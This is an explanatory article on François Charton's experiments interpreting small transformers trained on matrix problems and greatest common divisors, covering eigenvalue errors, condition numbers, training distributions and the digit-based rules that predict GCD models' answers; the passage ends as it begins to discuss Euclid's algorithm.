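# François Charton's experiments explaining transformers that do mathematics: matrices, greatest common divisors and what followed

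## Small transformers trained on mathematics, and the three results of 2022

François Charton is an AI researcher who trains small transformers on single mathematical problems and works out what they have learned. A transformer is the neural network design behind current language models, but Charton's are far smaller and are not trained on ordinary text. According to his home page, he has a degree in statistics and worked in media, advertising and software before becoming a research engineer at Meta, with a second affiliation at the École des Ponts, a French engineering school. By November 2025 he had moved from Meta to the company Axiom Math.

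Charton's method treats mathematics as translation. *Int2Int* (Charton, 2025), the manual for his training code, uses addition as an example. The pair 12 and 23 becomes the sequence +, 1, 2, +, 2, 3, which the model has to turn into +, 3, 5. Each symbol is a token. A program generates random problems along with their solutions. The transformer starts with random weights, which are its millions of adjustable parameters, and outputs a guess for each problem. The training procedure measures how far the guessed tokens are from the correct ones, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this with new problems. Charton gives the model no definition of addition, and he tests it on problems that were not in the training data.

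Researchers can explain a trained network from its weights or from its outputs. In an explanation from weights, they reconstruct the network's computation from its parameters and its activations, the intermediate numbers it produces on the way to an answer. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, trained a simplified transformer to fill in missing blocks of matrices, wrote out its layers as algebra, and found the same update rule in three different settings. In an explanation from outputs, researchers test the network on chosen inputs to find rules that predict its answers, right and wrong, without examining its parameters or activations.

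Most work on mathematical transformers examines the models' weights, as Charton and Narayanan (2025) note in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, but Charton studies their outputs. He took this approach with matrices in 2022, with the greatest common divisor in *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023), and, together with Ashvni Narayanan, with the Collatz sequence, which follows a simple rule on whole numbers but has famously complicated behavior.

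The matrix paper, Charton's *What is my math transformer doing?* (2022), answered three common criticisms of transformers. The first was that they are black boxes, so no one could tell whether a model had learned the concepts a problem requires or was interpolating between memorized examples. The second was that they hallucinate, producing absurd answers where a sensible method would stay roughly right or admit failure. The third was that they are brittle and break down on problems unlike those in their training data.

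Charton had built the experimental set-up a year earlier. *Linear algebra with transformers* (Charton, 2021) reported accuracies above 90% on nine matrix problems. Linear algebra suits this kind of study because its theory is complete, so for any wrong answer a mathematician can say exactly which property of the right answer it lacks.

### Right eigenvalues in wrong answers

A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one vector, or arrow, into another. It usually changes the arrow's direction. An eigenvector of a matrix M is an arrow v that M only stretches, shrinks or flips, so that Mv = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. For example, the 2×2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) triples the arrow (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so the matrix's eigenvalues are 3 and 1.

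Those two arrows are perpendicular because the matrix is symmetric, meaning that its entries mirror each other across the diagonal. By the spectral theorem, every symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Scaled to length 1 and set side by side as columns, they form an orthogonal matrix H. Swapping the rows and columns of an orthogonal matrix gives its inverse (Hᵀ = H⁻¹), and the product HᵀMH has the eigenvalues on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Finding the eigenvalues and H is called diagonalization.

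Charton trained a transformer to do this for symmetric 5×5 matrices with random entries between −10 and 10. The model wrote each number in its answer as three tokens: a sign, a block of three digits and a power of ten, so 3.14 comes out as +, 314 and 10⁻². He trained it only to match the tokens of the correct answer. He counted an answer as correct if HᵀMH came within 5% of the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues.

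The model was right on 92.0% of 50,000 test matrices. Its eigenvalues were within 1% of the true ones in 99.9% of cases, and every row and column of H had a length between 0.99 and 1.01 in 98.9% of cases. About 4,000 answers were wrong, but only about 50 of the 50,000 had eigenvalues off by more than 1%, so nearly every wrong answer had eigenvalues within 1% of the true ones.

The same pattern was clearer in weaker models. One that Charton stopped halfway through training, at 70% accuracy, still got the eigenvalues right in 99.6% of cases. A model for 6×6 matrices reached only 43% accuracy, but it got the eigenvalues right in 99.6% of cases and the lengths right in 93.1%.

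The failures came from the angles between neighboring rows and between neighboring columns of H. In 99.5% of the correct answers, all these pairs were within 0.03 radians (under 2 degrees) of perpendicular. In 90% of the failures, at least one pair was further off.

Charton concludes that the model had learned deep mathematical properties of the problem, but the evidence is uneven. Every H in the training data had columns of length 1, so a model could learn to produce such columns without using its input at all. Eigenvalues are better evidence because they differ from matrix to matrix, but they are also the easy half of the task. In later experiments in the same paper, a model needed 3.6 million examples to reach 99% accuracy on eigenvalues alone, and about 50 million to reach 90% on full diagonalization. A model that gets the eigenvalues right but still makes errors in the eigenvectors is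 roughly what one would expect partway through training. Perpendicular eigenvectors are also central to the spectral theorem, so it is a little generous to say that the failing models had learned it.

The diagnosis of the failures holds up better, even though part of it follows from the mathematics. If a symmetric matrix has distinct eigenvalues, its eigenvectors must be perpendicular, so predicted columns that are not perpendicular cannot all be right. But the model could also have failed by predicting perpendicular columns that point in the wrong directions. It rarely did, and that finding does not follow from the theorem.

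### Predicting which answers fail

If the failures have a common cause, a single number might be enough to identify them. Charton used the condition number, written c, which is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any arrow divided by the smallest. An orthogonal matrix preserves every length, so its condition number is 1.

For diagonalization, Charton computed c(H) for each predicted matrix H. c(H) averaged 1.01 for correct answers and 1.28 for failures. Classifying an answer as correct whenever c(H) was below 1.045 was right in 99.3% of cases, compared with 92% for always guessing "correct". The rule identified 96.7% of the failures.

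Matrix inversion gave a stranger result. The inverse M⁻¹ undoes M, so the product M⁻¹M is the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Charton trained a second transformer to invert 5×5 matrices and accepted an answer P if PM came within 5% of I. The model passed this test 89.0% of the time, but 98.2% of its answers were within 5% of the true inverse. So about 84% of the answers that failed the test were close to the true inverse.

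How can a matrix be close to the inverse and still fail to invert? Since M⁻¹M = I,

PM − I = PM − M⁻¹M = (P − M⁻¹)M.

The error in P gets multiplied by M. Write ‖M‖ for the largest stretch of M, and suppose that P has a relative error ε, so that ‖P − M⁻¹‖ = ε‖M⁻¹‖. Then

‖PM − I‖ ≤ ε‖M⁻¹‖‖M‖ = ε·c(M),

because ‖M⁻¹‖ is 1 divided by the smallest stretch of M. A small error in P can therefore grow by a factor of up to the condition number.

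The 2×2 matrix with 1 and 0.01 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has condition number 100, and its inverse has 1 and 100 on the diagonal. If a model predicts 2 and 100 instead, the error measured by the sum of the entries is 1 out of 101, or about 1%. But multiplying the prediction by the original matrix gives 2 and 1 on the diagonal instead of 1 and 1, an error of 1 out of 2, or 50%.

The data fit this account. The matrices the model inverted had an average condition number c(M) of 15.8, and those it failed on averaged 640.5. The rule "success if c(M) is below 62" was right in 98.0% of cases and predicted 89.8% of the failures. It uses only the input, so one can predict whether the model will succeed without running it.

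Only 0.4% of the model's answers, about 200 in 50,000, were more than 25% away from the true inverse, which is good evidence that it rarely hallucinated on this task.

The rule c(M) < 62 identifies which problems are hard, but it explains much less about how the transformer solves the others. The derivation above applies to anything that produces an approximate inverse, including a textbook algorithm that rounds its output. Here, each number had three digits, which allows an error of up to 0.5% in each entry. At a condition number of 62, the bound guarantees a pass only if P is accurate to about 0.08%, which three digits cannot ensure. Most matrices do better than this worst-case bound, but at condition numbers in the hundreds, even a perfect inverse could fail the test after being rounded to three digits. Some of the model's failures may therefore come from the number format.

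Charton proposed using such rules as "verifiers", outside routines that predict whether a model's answer is right. He conceded that they have little practical use in linear algebra, where a few multiplications check any answer. He suggested they would matter more in theorem proving, but the paper gives no example from that field.

### Training on one kind of matrix, testing on another

Charton's own earlier work gave some support to the charge of brittleness. The obvious way to make a random symmetric matrix is to draw its entries independently from a bell curve, which produces what mathematicians call a Wigner matrix. A histogram of the eigenvalues of a large Wigner matrix takes the shape of a semicircle. In 2021 Charton had found that models trained on Wigner matrices failed on matrices whose eigenvalues followed other distributions.

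In 2022 he tested this more widely, on the task of computing eigenvalues alone. He split a Wigner matrix into eigenvalues and eigenvectors, replaced the eigenvalues with draws from another distribution and put the matrix back together. Some replacements came from a uniform distribution, in which every value in a fixed range is equally likely. Others came from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, or from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Neither of these has an upper limit, so they occasionally produce large eigenvalues. He also made matrices with only positive eigenvalues, either by dropping the eigenvalues' minus signs or by multiplying a random matrix by its transpose, which gives eigenvalues that follow a Marchenko–Pastur distribution.

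The table gives Charton's main results as the percentage of test matrices each model solved. The 8×8 models had been trained on 36 million examples.

| Size | Trained on | Semicircle test | Uniform test | Laplace test | Positive semicircle test | Marchenko–Pastur test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | Semicircle | 100 | 34 | 39 | 1 | 0 |
| 5×5 | Uniform | 93 | 100 | 70 | 92 | 2 |
| 5×5 | Gaussian | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
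| 5×5 | Laplace | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5×5 | Positive semicircle | 0 | 5 | 4 | 100 | 20 |
| 8×8 | Semicircle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8×8 | Uniform | 91 | 100 | 57 | 89 | 0 |
| 8×8 | Gaussian | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 41 |
| 8×8 | Laplace | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

Semicircle matrices, the default training data, turned out to be the worst choice. A model trained on 5×5 semicircle matrices was perfect on matrices of that kind and nearly useless on others, while the Gaussian and Laplace models worked on almost all of them. They also learned faster, even when tested on semicircle matrices. To reach 99% accuracy on those, the Gaussian model needed 2.4 million examples, the Laplace model 2.7 million, and the semicircle model 3.6 million. (The row of zeros for 8×8 is not evidence about generalization, since that model had not yet learned its own training distribution.) Full diagonalization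 followed a similar pattern at lower accuracies. So the critics were right about models trained on the standard random matrices, but a better training set largely fixed the problem.

Charton tested and rejected one possible explanation for why Gaussian and Laplace eigenvalues help so much, which was that they supply more edge cases, in this task unusually large eigenvalues. In an appendix, he switched to the inversion of symmetric matrices, where the edge cases are matrices with large condition numbers. The uniform distribution produces the fewest of these, with a 90th percentile condition number of 38.9, against 99.5 for Laplace. If the explanation were right, the uniform model should have generalized worst. It did about as well as the other two, scoring 67% on semicircle matrices and 76% on positive ones, against 65% and 76% for the Laplace model. Charton suggested that some distributions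 may be robust across many tasks, but he said this needed confirmation, and it doesn't explain why they would be robust.

Charton's boldest claim was that these results rule out interpolation between memorized examples. Half of all Gaussian eigenvalues are negative, so an 8×8 matrix has only positive ones with probability 1/2⁸, or about 0.4%. Charton concluded that the training data barely overlapped with a test set of matrices with positive semicircle eigenvalues, yet the Gaussian model scored 100% on that set.

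But 0.4% of 36 million is about 140,000. The model had seen plenty of all-positive matrices.

That is still far too few for lookup. A symmetric 8×8 matrix has 28 independent entries off the diagonal, and their signs alone allow 268 million combinations, so a typical test matrix has no close neighbor among the 140,000. Charton's argument therefore holds if interpolation means finding similar memorized examples and averaging their answers, but not if it means fitting a smooth function across a region that the training data cover. All-positive matrices lie inside the region that Gaussian training data cover, and such a fit is plausible because changing a symmetric matrix never moves its eigenvalues by more than the size of the change.

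The tests were also narrower than the variety of distributions suggests. Charton changed the eigenvalues from one test set to the next, but the eigenvectors always pointed in uniformly random directions, which is seldom true of matrices from engineering or statistics. The Gaussian model's score on Marchenko–Pastur matrices also fell as the matrices grew, from 99% at 5×5 to 41% at 8×8 and 3% at 10×10, where Charton used a deeper network.

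A later and more critical paper, *Understanding and Relaxing the Limitations of Transformers for Linear Algebra*, for the 2026 ICLR conference, found that existing transformers for linear algebra generalize poorly to other matrix distributions and sizes. It concluded that they act as "statistical interpolators" and have not discovered general algorithms. It improved results on matrices from outside the training distribution both by redesigning the network and by training on structured matrices. Charton had shown that the choice of training data can help a model generalize far beyond the matrices it usually sees, but his models' outputs could not show whether they did this by learning an algorithm or by fitting the data very well.

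## 2023 to 2024: the rules that predict a GCD model's answers

After matrices, Charton turned to the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. The GCD of 160 and 120 is 40. He posted his paper on the problem in August 2023 as *Can transformers learn the greatest common divisor?* and later renamed it *Learning the greatest common divisor*. In 2024 he presented it as a spotlight poster at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

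Putting a fraction in lowest terms means dividing its top and bottom by their GCD. In an appendix, Charton reports training transformers on fractions written in base 10, with numbers up to 100,000. They identified the larger of two fractions in 100% of test cases, but put only 0.14% of fractions in lowest terms.

### Two ways to score a model

For the main experiments, Charton drew pairs of numbers uniformly between 1 and one million and wrote them in a chosen base, which is the number of digit symbols available. In base 10, the pair 160 and 120 becomes +, 1, 6, 0, +, 1, 2, 0, and the answer is +, 4, 0. In base 30, 160 is 5 × 30 + 10, so the same pair becomes +, 5, 10, +, 4, 0, where 10 is a single symbol.

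The standard model had four layers and about 34 million parameters. Charton generated new pairs throughout training, and because there are 10¹² possible pairs, these almost never included a test problem. He measured training time in epochs of 300,000 examples and tested the model after each epoch.

Charton used two test sets of 100,000 pairs each. The first contained uniformly drawn pairs, and a model's accuracy is the share of these it answers correctly. The second contained about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100, and he used it to count how many of those GCDs a model gets right.

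A model could have high accuracy and still get few GCDs right. The base-10 model had an accuracy of 84.7% but got only 13 GCDs right. The base-420 model reached 96.8% and got 38 right, while the base-31 model reached 61.3% and got 2 right.

The reason is that most random pairs have a small GCD. By a formula that Ernesto Cesàro published in 1883, the probability that two random numbers have GCD k is

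P(GCD = k) = 6/(π²k²).

This gives 61% for a GCD of 1 and 15% for a GCD of 2. The values from 1 to 10 account for 94% of all pairs, so the other 90 values on the second test make up only about 5% of the first. A program that always answers 1 would score 61% on the first test, almost as much as the base-31 model. On its own, the 96.8% for base 420 suggests that the problem is nearly solved, but that model was wrong on 62 of the 100 values.

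Charton reproduced the gap in the *Int2Int* manual by rerunning the experiment in base 1000 for one epoch, which took about six minutes on one graphics card. The model got 83.2% of 10,000 random pairs right, and its correct answers were all 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 20 or 40. These numbers have no prime factors other than 2 and 5, the primes that divide 1000.

### Three rules

Charton found that three rules describe the answers in every base he tried:

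- The model gives the same answer to almost all pairs (99.9%) that have the same true GCD.
- The correct answers are products of primes that divide the base.
- For any true GCD, the model's answer is the largest of its correct answers that divides that GCD.

In base 10, the 13 correct answers are 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. A pair with GCD 40 therefore gets the answer 40, a pair with GCD 15 gets 5, and a pair with GCD 7 gets 1. The table gives some of the answers Charton recorded in five bases.

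| True GCD | Base 2 | Base 10 | Base 30 | Base 31 | Base 420 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 15 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| 40 | 8 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| 48 | 16 | 16 | 24 | 1 | 48 |
| 62 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 31 | 2 |
| 98 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 14 |

In the matrix experiments, the condition number predicted whether an answer would be wrong, but the GCD rules also predict what the wrong answer will be. In base 10, the 13 GCDs that the model gets right determine its wrong answers for the other 87.

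The model probably relies on simple tests of the last digits. In base 2, a number is divisible by 2ⁿ exactly when it ends in at least n zeros. The numbers 8 and 12 are 1000 and 1100 in base 2, with three and two final zeros. The smaller count is two, so the model answers 2² = 4, which is correct. The numbers 7 and 14 are 111 and 1110. The first has no final zeros, so the model answers 2⁰ = 1, although the true GCD is 7. In base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, and the last two digits show whether it is divisible by 4 or 25. Testing for divisibility by 3 or 7 in base 10, or by 2 in base 31, involves every digit.

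This mechanism also explains why the answer depends only on the true GCD. A number divides both members of a pair exactly when it divides their GCD, so a model that checks both members against a fixed list of divisors will treat all pairs with the same GCD alike, without computing the GCD. Charton calls this sorting of pairs by GCD "a significant achievement", but that is too strong for base 31, where the model only separated multiples of 31 from everything else.

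Charton inferred the digit tests from the model's answers and did not look for them inside the network, where they would be hard to identify. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) studied transformers on another arithmetic task and tested whether a simple classifier could recover remainders that depend only on a number's last few digits. The classifier recovered them perfectly from the part of the network that processes the input, even when that part had random, untrained weights. The information is already in the input, so finding it in a trained network does not show that the network learned to compute it.

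Charton ties this kind of learning to the divisors of B², the square of the base, which are the numbers one can test for with the last two digits. This fits the results for bases 210 and 420 very well. The base-210 model got 32 values right, exactly the divisors of 210² up to 100. The base-420 model got 38 of the 40 divisors of 420² in that range, missing 49 and 98, and got no other values right.

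But it does not fit the smaller bases. In base 10, testing for divisibility by 16 takes the last four digits, because 16 does not divide 100 or 1,000. The base-2 model recognized 64, which takes the last six. The difference may be due to the length of the numbers. In bases 210 and 420, numbers up to a million have at most three digits, so a three-digit test would mean reading the whole number.

### The accuracy that the rules imply

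The rules can be checked against the accuracy scores. If a model is right exactly when the GCD is a product of the base's primes, its accuracy is the sum of Cesàro's probabilities over all such products. In base 10, these are the numbers 2ⁱ5ʲ, and the sum splits into two factors:

6/π² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) × (1 + 1/25 + 1/625 + …) = 6/π² × 4/3 × 25/24 ≈ 84.4%.

In general, each prime p that divides the base contributes the factor 1 + 1/p² + 1/p⁴ + … = p²/(p² − 1), so

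accuracy = 6/π² × the product of p²/(p² − 1) over those primes.

For bases with more than one prime factor, the formula in an appendix to Charton's paper differs from the direct sum. If A(p) is the accuracy in a base whose only prime factor is p, the printed formula for two primes p and q is 1 − (π²/6)(1 − A(p))(1 − A(q)), while the direct sum gives (π²/6)A(p)A(q). The printed formula is wrong because it multiplies failure rates instead of success rates.

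| Base | Direct sum (%) | Charton's formula (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| 6 | 91.2 | 90.2 | 91.5 |
| 10 | 84.4 | 88.6 | 84.7 |
| 15 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 71.7 |
| 30 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 94.7 |
| 210 | 97.0 | 96.3 | 95.5 |
| 420 | 97.0 | 96.3 | 96.8 |

The direct sum fits better in every composite base here except 210. Charton suggested that models fall short of his formula when they have not learned some powers of the base's primes. In base 10, however, the missing powers (32, 64, 125 and so on) account for only about 0.1 points of the formula's 4-point error. So the rules are better supported than the paper's appendix suggests.

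Missing powers do explain the result for base 210, where the model never learned 8 or 27. Summing only over products of the powers it learned gives a predicted score of 95.3%, against 95.5% observed. The same correction gives 94.6% for base 30 and 96.7% for base 420, both within 0.1 points of the observed scores. In the smallest bases, the observed scores are slightly higher than the rules predict. Charton attributes this to sampling error in the test set, and reporting the best of six runs would also raise the scores.

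Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, used a similar calculation to explain a different model. The task was to tell whether a number is squarefree, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it. Of all whole numbers, 60.8% (6/π²) are squarefree. The transformer was given only the number's remainders after division by each of the first 100 primes. It is hard to tell from these whether 4 or 9 divides the number, but the model still reached 70.6% accuracy.

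Lowry-Duda first suspected that the model was reconstructing the number from its remainders, but several follow-up experiments gave evidence against this. A model given only the remainders for 2 and 3 then scored 70.1%, which revealed a simpler explanation based on whether the number is odd or even. About 81% of odd numbers are squarefree but only 41% of even ones are, so guessing "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones is right 70.3% of the time. Lowry-Duda compared this shortcut to the last-digit tests of the GCD models. But the evidence for the GCD rules is stronger, because they predict both individual answers and the average score.

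### Learning in steps

The GCD models learned their correct answers in batches. In base 30, Charton's model started with 17 correct answers, the products of {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 9} and {1, 5} up to 100. It learned 25, 50, 75 and 100 around epoch 50, for a total of 21. It added 8, 24, 40 and 72 around epoch 220, and 27 and 54 around epoch 660, for a total of 27. When the model learned a new prime power, it also learned the products of that power with the divisors it had already learned, as one would expect if it combines separate divisibility tests.

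The order in which the model learned the batches also supports the digit tests. In base 30, it did not learn 8 long before 25, as it should have if only frequency mattered. Both numbers are divisible by 8 in about one random pair in 64, and by 25 in only one in 625. But testing divisibility by 25 in base 30 takes only the last two digits, while testing for 8 takes three. In base 210, where 9, 25 and 49 all take two digits, the model learned them in order of frequency, at about epochs 30, 400 and 500. These timings come from individual runs, so they are suggestive at best.

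Model size made little difference to accuracy. Charton tried models ranging from a single layer with 0.3 million parameters up to 714 million parameters. The smallest and largest scored 61.3% and 61.1% in base 31, and 93.3% and 93.4% in base 30. In language modeling, by contrast, larger transformers do much better. This suggests that the choice of base limited these models more than their capacity did.

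However, accuracy is a coarse measure for this comparison. The standard base-30 model scored 94.7%, and the gap of about 1.3 points matches what the rules imply for a model that has not learned 8 and its multiples. Model size or training length may have affected which GCDs the models learned, even though their accuracies are similar.

### Small primes in large bases

In base 1000, the digit tests never reveal divisors such as 3, so they should limit what the model can learn. As expected, the model first learned products of 2s and 5s, then made no visible progress for about 100 epochs, or 30 million examples. But it learned to recognize the divisor 3 between epochs 188 and 193.

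Along with 3, Charton's model learned the products of 3 and its earlier divisors. By epoch 220, it was answering correctly when the GCD was 3, 6, 12, 15 or 24. It still answered 3 when the GCD was 9 and 6 when the GCD was 18, as the rules predict for a model that has learned 3 but not 9.

In base 2023, which is 7 × 17², the model learned the GCDs 1, 7 and 17 within about 10 epochs and then stalled. It learned 3 around epoch 100, 2 around epoch 200 and 4 around epoch 600, each along with its products with the divisors already learned. It finished with 16 correct GCDs, and accuracy rose from 63% to 91%. Summing Cesàro's probabilities over products of the divisors it had learned gives 90.8%, so the calculation still predicts accuracy after the model learns primes that don't divide the base.

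Models learned 3 in large bases such as 1000 but never in base 10, although they were trained on the same uniform pairs. The test for 3 is the same in bases 10 and 1000, since a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. For nearly every number, the model has to combine up to six digits in base 10 but only two in base 1000. However, in base 1000 it has to learn a remainder for each of 1,000 symbols, and nothing about the symbols reveals it. Having fewer digits to combine could explain why the model succeeded, and having more remainders to learn could explain why it took so long, but Charton's experiments do not test this.

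Only one of the three rules needed to change. The correct answers were now products of the base's primes and of small primes that the model had learned, roughly in increasing order. The other two rules held except while the model was learning a new GCD. At epoch 220, for example, the base-1000 model was still learning 32, and it answered sometimes 16 and sometimes 32 when that was the correct GCD.

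The revised rule is weaker than the original, which gave a model's possible correct answers from the base alone, before training began. The revised rule also requires checking which small primes the model has learned, and the timing varied a lot between runs. In base 2401, one run learned 2 at epoch 39 and 3 at epoch 346, while another learned 3 at epoch 117 and 2 at epoch 399.

Charton called these sudden gains "grokking", a word Power and colleagues introduced in 2022 for "generalization far after overfitting". Typically, a network memorizes a fixed set of training problems, fails on new ones, and learns to solve those much later. Charton's models could not overfit in this way because they kept getting new problems. In the workshop version of the paper, he wrote that the label was "not entirely correct" and that the similarity lay in the sudden change after a long stall. Other researchers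 also use the word loosely, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the definition is not strict.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained transformers on a single step of the Collatz rule, using fixed training sets of different sizes. In base 8, every model fitted its training set within 1,500 training steps. Models trained on about 8,000 or more different integers learned to solve new problems at about the same time, while those trained on fewer took tens of thousands of steps or never learned to. The delay there came from a shortage of distinct training examples. Charton's GCD models stalled even with a practically unlimited supply of examples, so their delay must have had a different cause.

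## 2023 to 2025: how training data changed what GCD models learned, and when the rules failed

The GCD models described so far were trained on pairs sampled uniformly from the whole numbers up to one million. Because 90% of those numbers are above 100,000, the models almost never saw an easy pair like 6 and 9. Charton contrasted this with school, where children master small examples before large ones. He changed the distribution of the training pairs, first for the two numbers (the operands) and then for their GCD (the outcome), and kept both test sets the same.

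### Small numbers in the training data

For log-uniform sampling, Charton drew x uniformly between 0 and the natural logarithm of one million and rounded eˣ to a whole number, so numbers of every length from one to six digits were equally common. Both numbers were below 100 in 11% of pairs. Over 300 million examples, that makes about 33 million such pairs, whereas uniform sampling would produce only about three in total.

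The number of correct GCDs rose from 13 to 48 in base 10 and from 2 to 44 in base 31. Base 2401 did best, with 73. Accuracy rose from 61–97%, depending on the base, to 94–99%. The test pairs still consisted mostly of six-digit numbers, so the models got better at large numbers by training on fewer of them. Gaussian and Laplace training data had a similar effect in the matrix experiments.

Log-uniform sampling made large GCDs somewhat rarer, because a pair can only have GCD 100 if both numbers are at least 100, which is true of four in nine log-uniform pairs. The gain therefore can't come from more examples with large GCDs. Charton's explanation is that the model memorizes easy cases and learns harder ones from them. Another explanation is possible, at least in large bases. Half of all log-uniform numbers have a single digit in base 1000, so the model can learn what each symbol is divisible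 by before it has to combine symbols. Charton's experiments don't show which explanation is right.

Changing the training distribution also helped on at least one other problem. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained a similar model to find the remainder when aᵇ is divided by c. Drawing a and b log-uniformly raised test accuracy from 13% to 80%. But Charton and Narayanan found that new training distributions did not help on the Collatz problem.

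Charton lists 27 values up to 100 that his best log-uniform models still got wrong:

| True GCD | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| The 16 primes from 29 to 97 | 1 |
| 58, 62, 74, 82, 86, 94 | 2 |
| 87, 93 | 3 |
| 49 | 7 |
| 81 | 27 |
| 98 | 14 |

Each wrong answer is the largest correct answer that divides the true GCD, as the rules from the uniform experiments predict. The list also fits the accuracy scores. By Cesàro's formula, the 27 GCDs on the list account for 0.5% of random pairs, and GCDs above 100 account for another 0.6%. Accuracy should therefore lie between 98.9% and 99.5%, depending on how many of the GCDs above 100 the model gets right, and the model using base 2401 scored 99.1%.

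Charton gives the same list for bases 1024, 2401 and 2744, but it cannot be exact for all three, because he reports 71, 73 and 72 correct values for them. It is also odd that a base-2401 model would miss 49. Since 2401 is 7⁴, the last digit alone determines whether 49 divides a number, and models trained on uniform pairs in that base had learned 49.

### Large GCDs in the training data

Large GCDs are rare among random pairs, which slows learning. When Charton drew 5% of the training pairs from a set in which GCDs were equally common, the base-30 model predicted 27 GCDs correctly by epoch 175 instead of epoch 660. In large bases, this did not help, and models often predicted fewer GCDs correctly.

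He then made the GCDs themselves log-uniform. He drew a GCD k between 1 and 100 with probability proportional to 1/k, drew two numbers with no common factor, and multiplied both by k. This lowered the share of pairs with GCD 1 from 61% to 19% and made a GCD of 100 about 32 times as common.

With uniform operands, this helped models learn new primes or prime powers that don't divide the base in only 9 of 35 bases. The base-30 model learned 29 and 31, which Charton called counter-intuitive because he expected small primes. But 29 and 31 are one less and one more than the base, like 9 and 11 in base 10, so they have similar simple tests. A number is divisible by 29 in base 30 exactly when the sum of its digits is, and by 31 exactly when the alternating sum (adding and subtracting digits in turn) is. The base-211 model learned 2, 3, 5 and 7, which divide 210, and 4, which divides 212, so the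 same tests work for them. Digit sums don't explain every case, since the base-420 model learned 13, which divides neither 419 nor 421. But they suggest that the models had learned other easy digit tests after those based on last digits.

Training on log-uniform operands and outcomes together gave much better results. With every base from 1000 up, models predicted 87 to 91 GCDs correctly. The models that reached 91 missed only the nine primes from 59 to 97. Making large GCDs slightly more common, with probabilities proportional to 1/√k, raised the best result to 92.

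The accuracy scores of the log-uniform models cast some doubt on Charton's claim that their predictions "remain fully explainable". A model that follows the rules and misses only those nine primes and all GCDs above 100 should score 99.3% on random pairs. The models with 91 correct values scored between 97.6% and 97.9%. So they got at least 1.4% of random pairs wrong that they should have got right under the rules, which allow for only about 0.1% of exceptions.

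### Equally common GCDs

If balancing the GCDs helps, perfect balance might seem best. Charton tried this by making all GCDs from 1 to 100 equally common in training, with numbers otherwise drawn uniformly. The base-10 model's accuracy then swung wildly from one epoch to the next, while its number of correct GCDs barely moved:

| | Epoch 266 | Epoch 267 | Epoch 268 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer for GCD 1, 3, 7, 9, 11, … | 1 | 11 or 19 | 73 |
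| Answer for GCD 2, 6, 14, 18, … | 2 | 66 | 26 |
| Answer for GCD 4, 12, … | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| Answer for GCD 5, 15, … | 5 | 55 | 55 |
| Correct GCDs | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| Accuracy on random pairs | 81% | 6% | 4% |

The model still sorted pairs into the same classes, using divisibility by 2, 4, 5 and so on, and only its answer for each class changed. At any time, it predicts one GCD in each class correctly, so the number of correct GCDs equals the number of classes and grows only when the model learns a new divisor. Accuracy depends mostly on whether the answer for the first class is 1, because 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1. Adding up Cesàro's probabilities for the GCDs that were correct at each epoch gives 80%, 6% and 4%, very close to the observed scores.

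The answers drift because nothing in the training data favors one over another. A model that checks only for factors of 2 and 5 cannot distinguish a GCD of 1 from a GCD of 3 or 7, so it groups together all pairs whose GCD has neither factor. Among random pairs, 84% of this class has GCD 1, so 1 is clearly the best answer. When all GCDs are equally common, the class contains 40 equally likely values, and the best the model can do is give each nearly the same probability, about 2.5%. It outputs only the most probable value, so a tiny change in the weights can replace 1 with 73. The changes inside the network may be much smaller than the swings in its answers suggest.

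This changes what the original rules mean. The rule "the largest correct answer that divides the true GCD" is only partly arithmetic. Divisibility tests sort the GCDs into classes, but the model predicts the smallest member of each class because of how often each GCD occurs in training.

In base 1000, even the weaker regularity failed. The model had 14 classes by epoch 180, then learned to recognize multiples of 11, 3 and 7, in that order. As the number of classes grew, it stopped giving one answer per class. By epoch 400, it gave 18 different answers for pairs with GCD 1, none of them more than 13% of the time.

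Yet the model went on to learn individual GCDs, starting with the largest, whose classes have the fewest members. By epoch 740 it got 95 of the 100 GCDs right, but it answered correctly for only 43% of pairs with GCD 1, 74% with GCD 2 and 85% with GCD 3. At those rates it would get at most 60% of random pairs right, slightly fewer than a program that always answers 1.

In longer runs, bases 2023, 2187, 4913 and 10000 each reached 99, though base 2209 reached 57 and base 1000 only 71 in the same series. Charton's highest scores therefore came from training data that broke his rules, and he concluded that the rules need an unbalanced distribution of GCDs. This conflict between high scores and the rules is real but limited. The models trained on the same mix of GCDs as the test that counts correct values, which gave them an advantage on that test. A model that got every GCD right would also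 be easy to describe again, but Charton could no longer predict the mistakes of a model that was still learning.

### A sieve, but not Euclid's algorithm

The standard way to compute a GCD is Euclid's algorithm, which replaces the larger number with the remainder after division by the smaller one until the remainder is zero:

gcd(160, 120) = gcd(120, 40) = gcd(40, 0) = 40.

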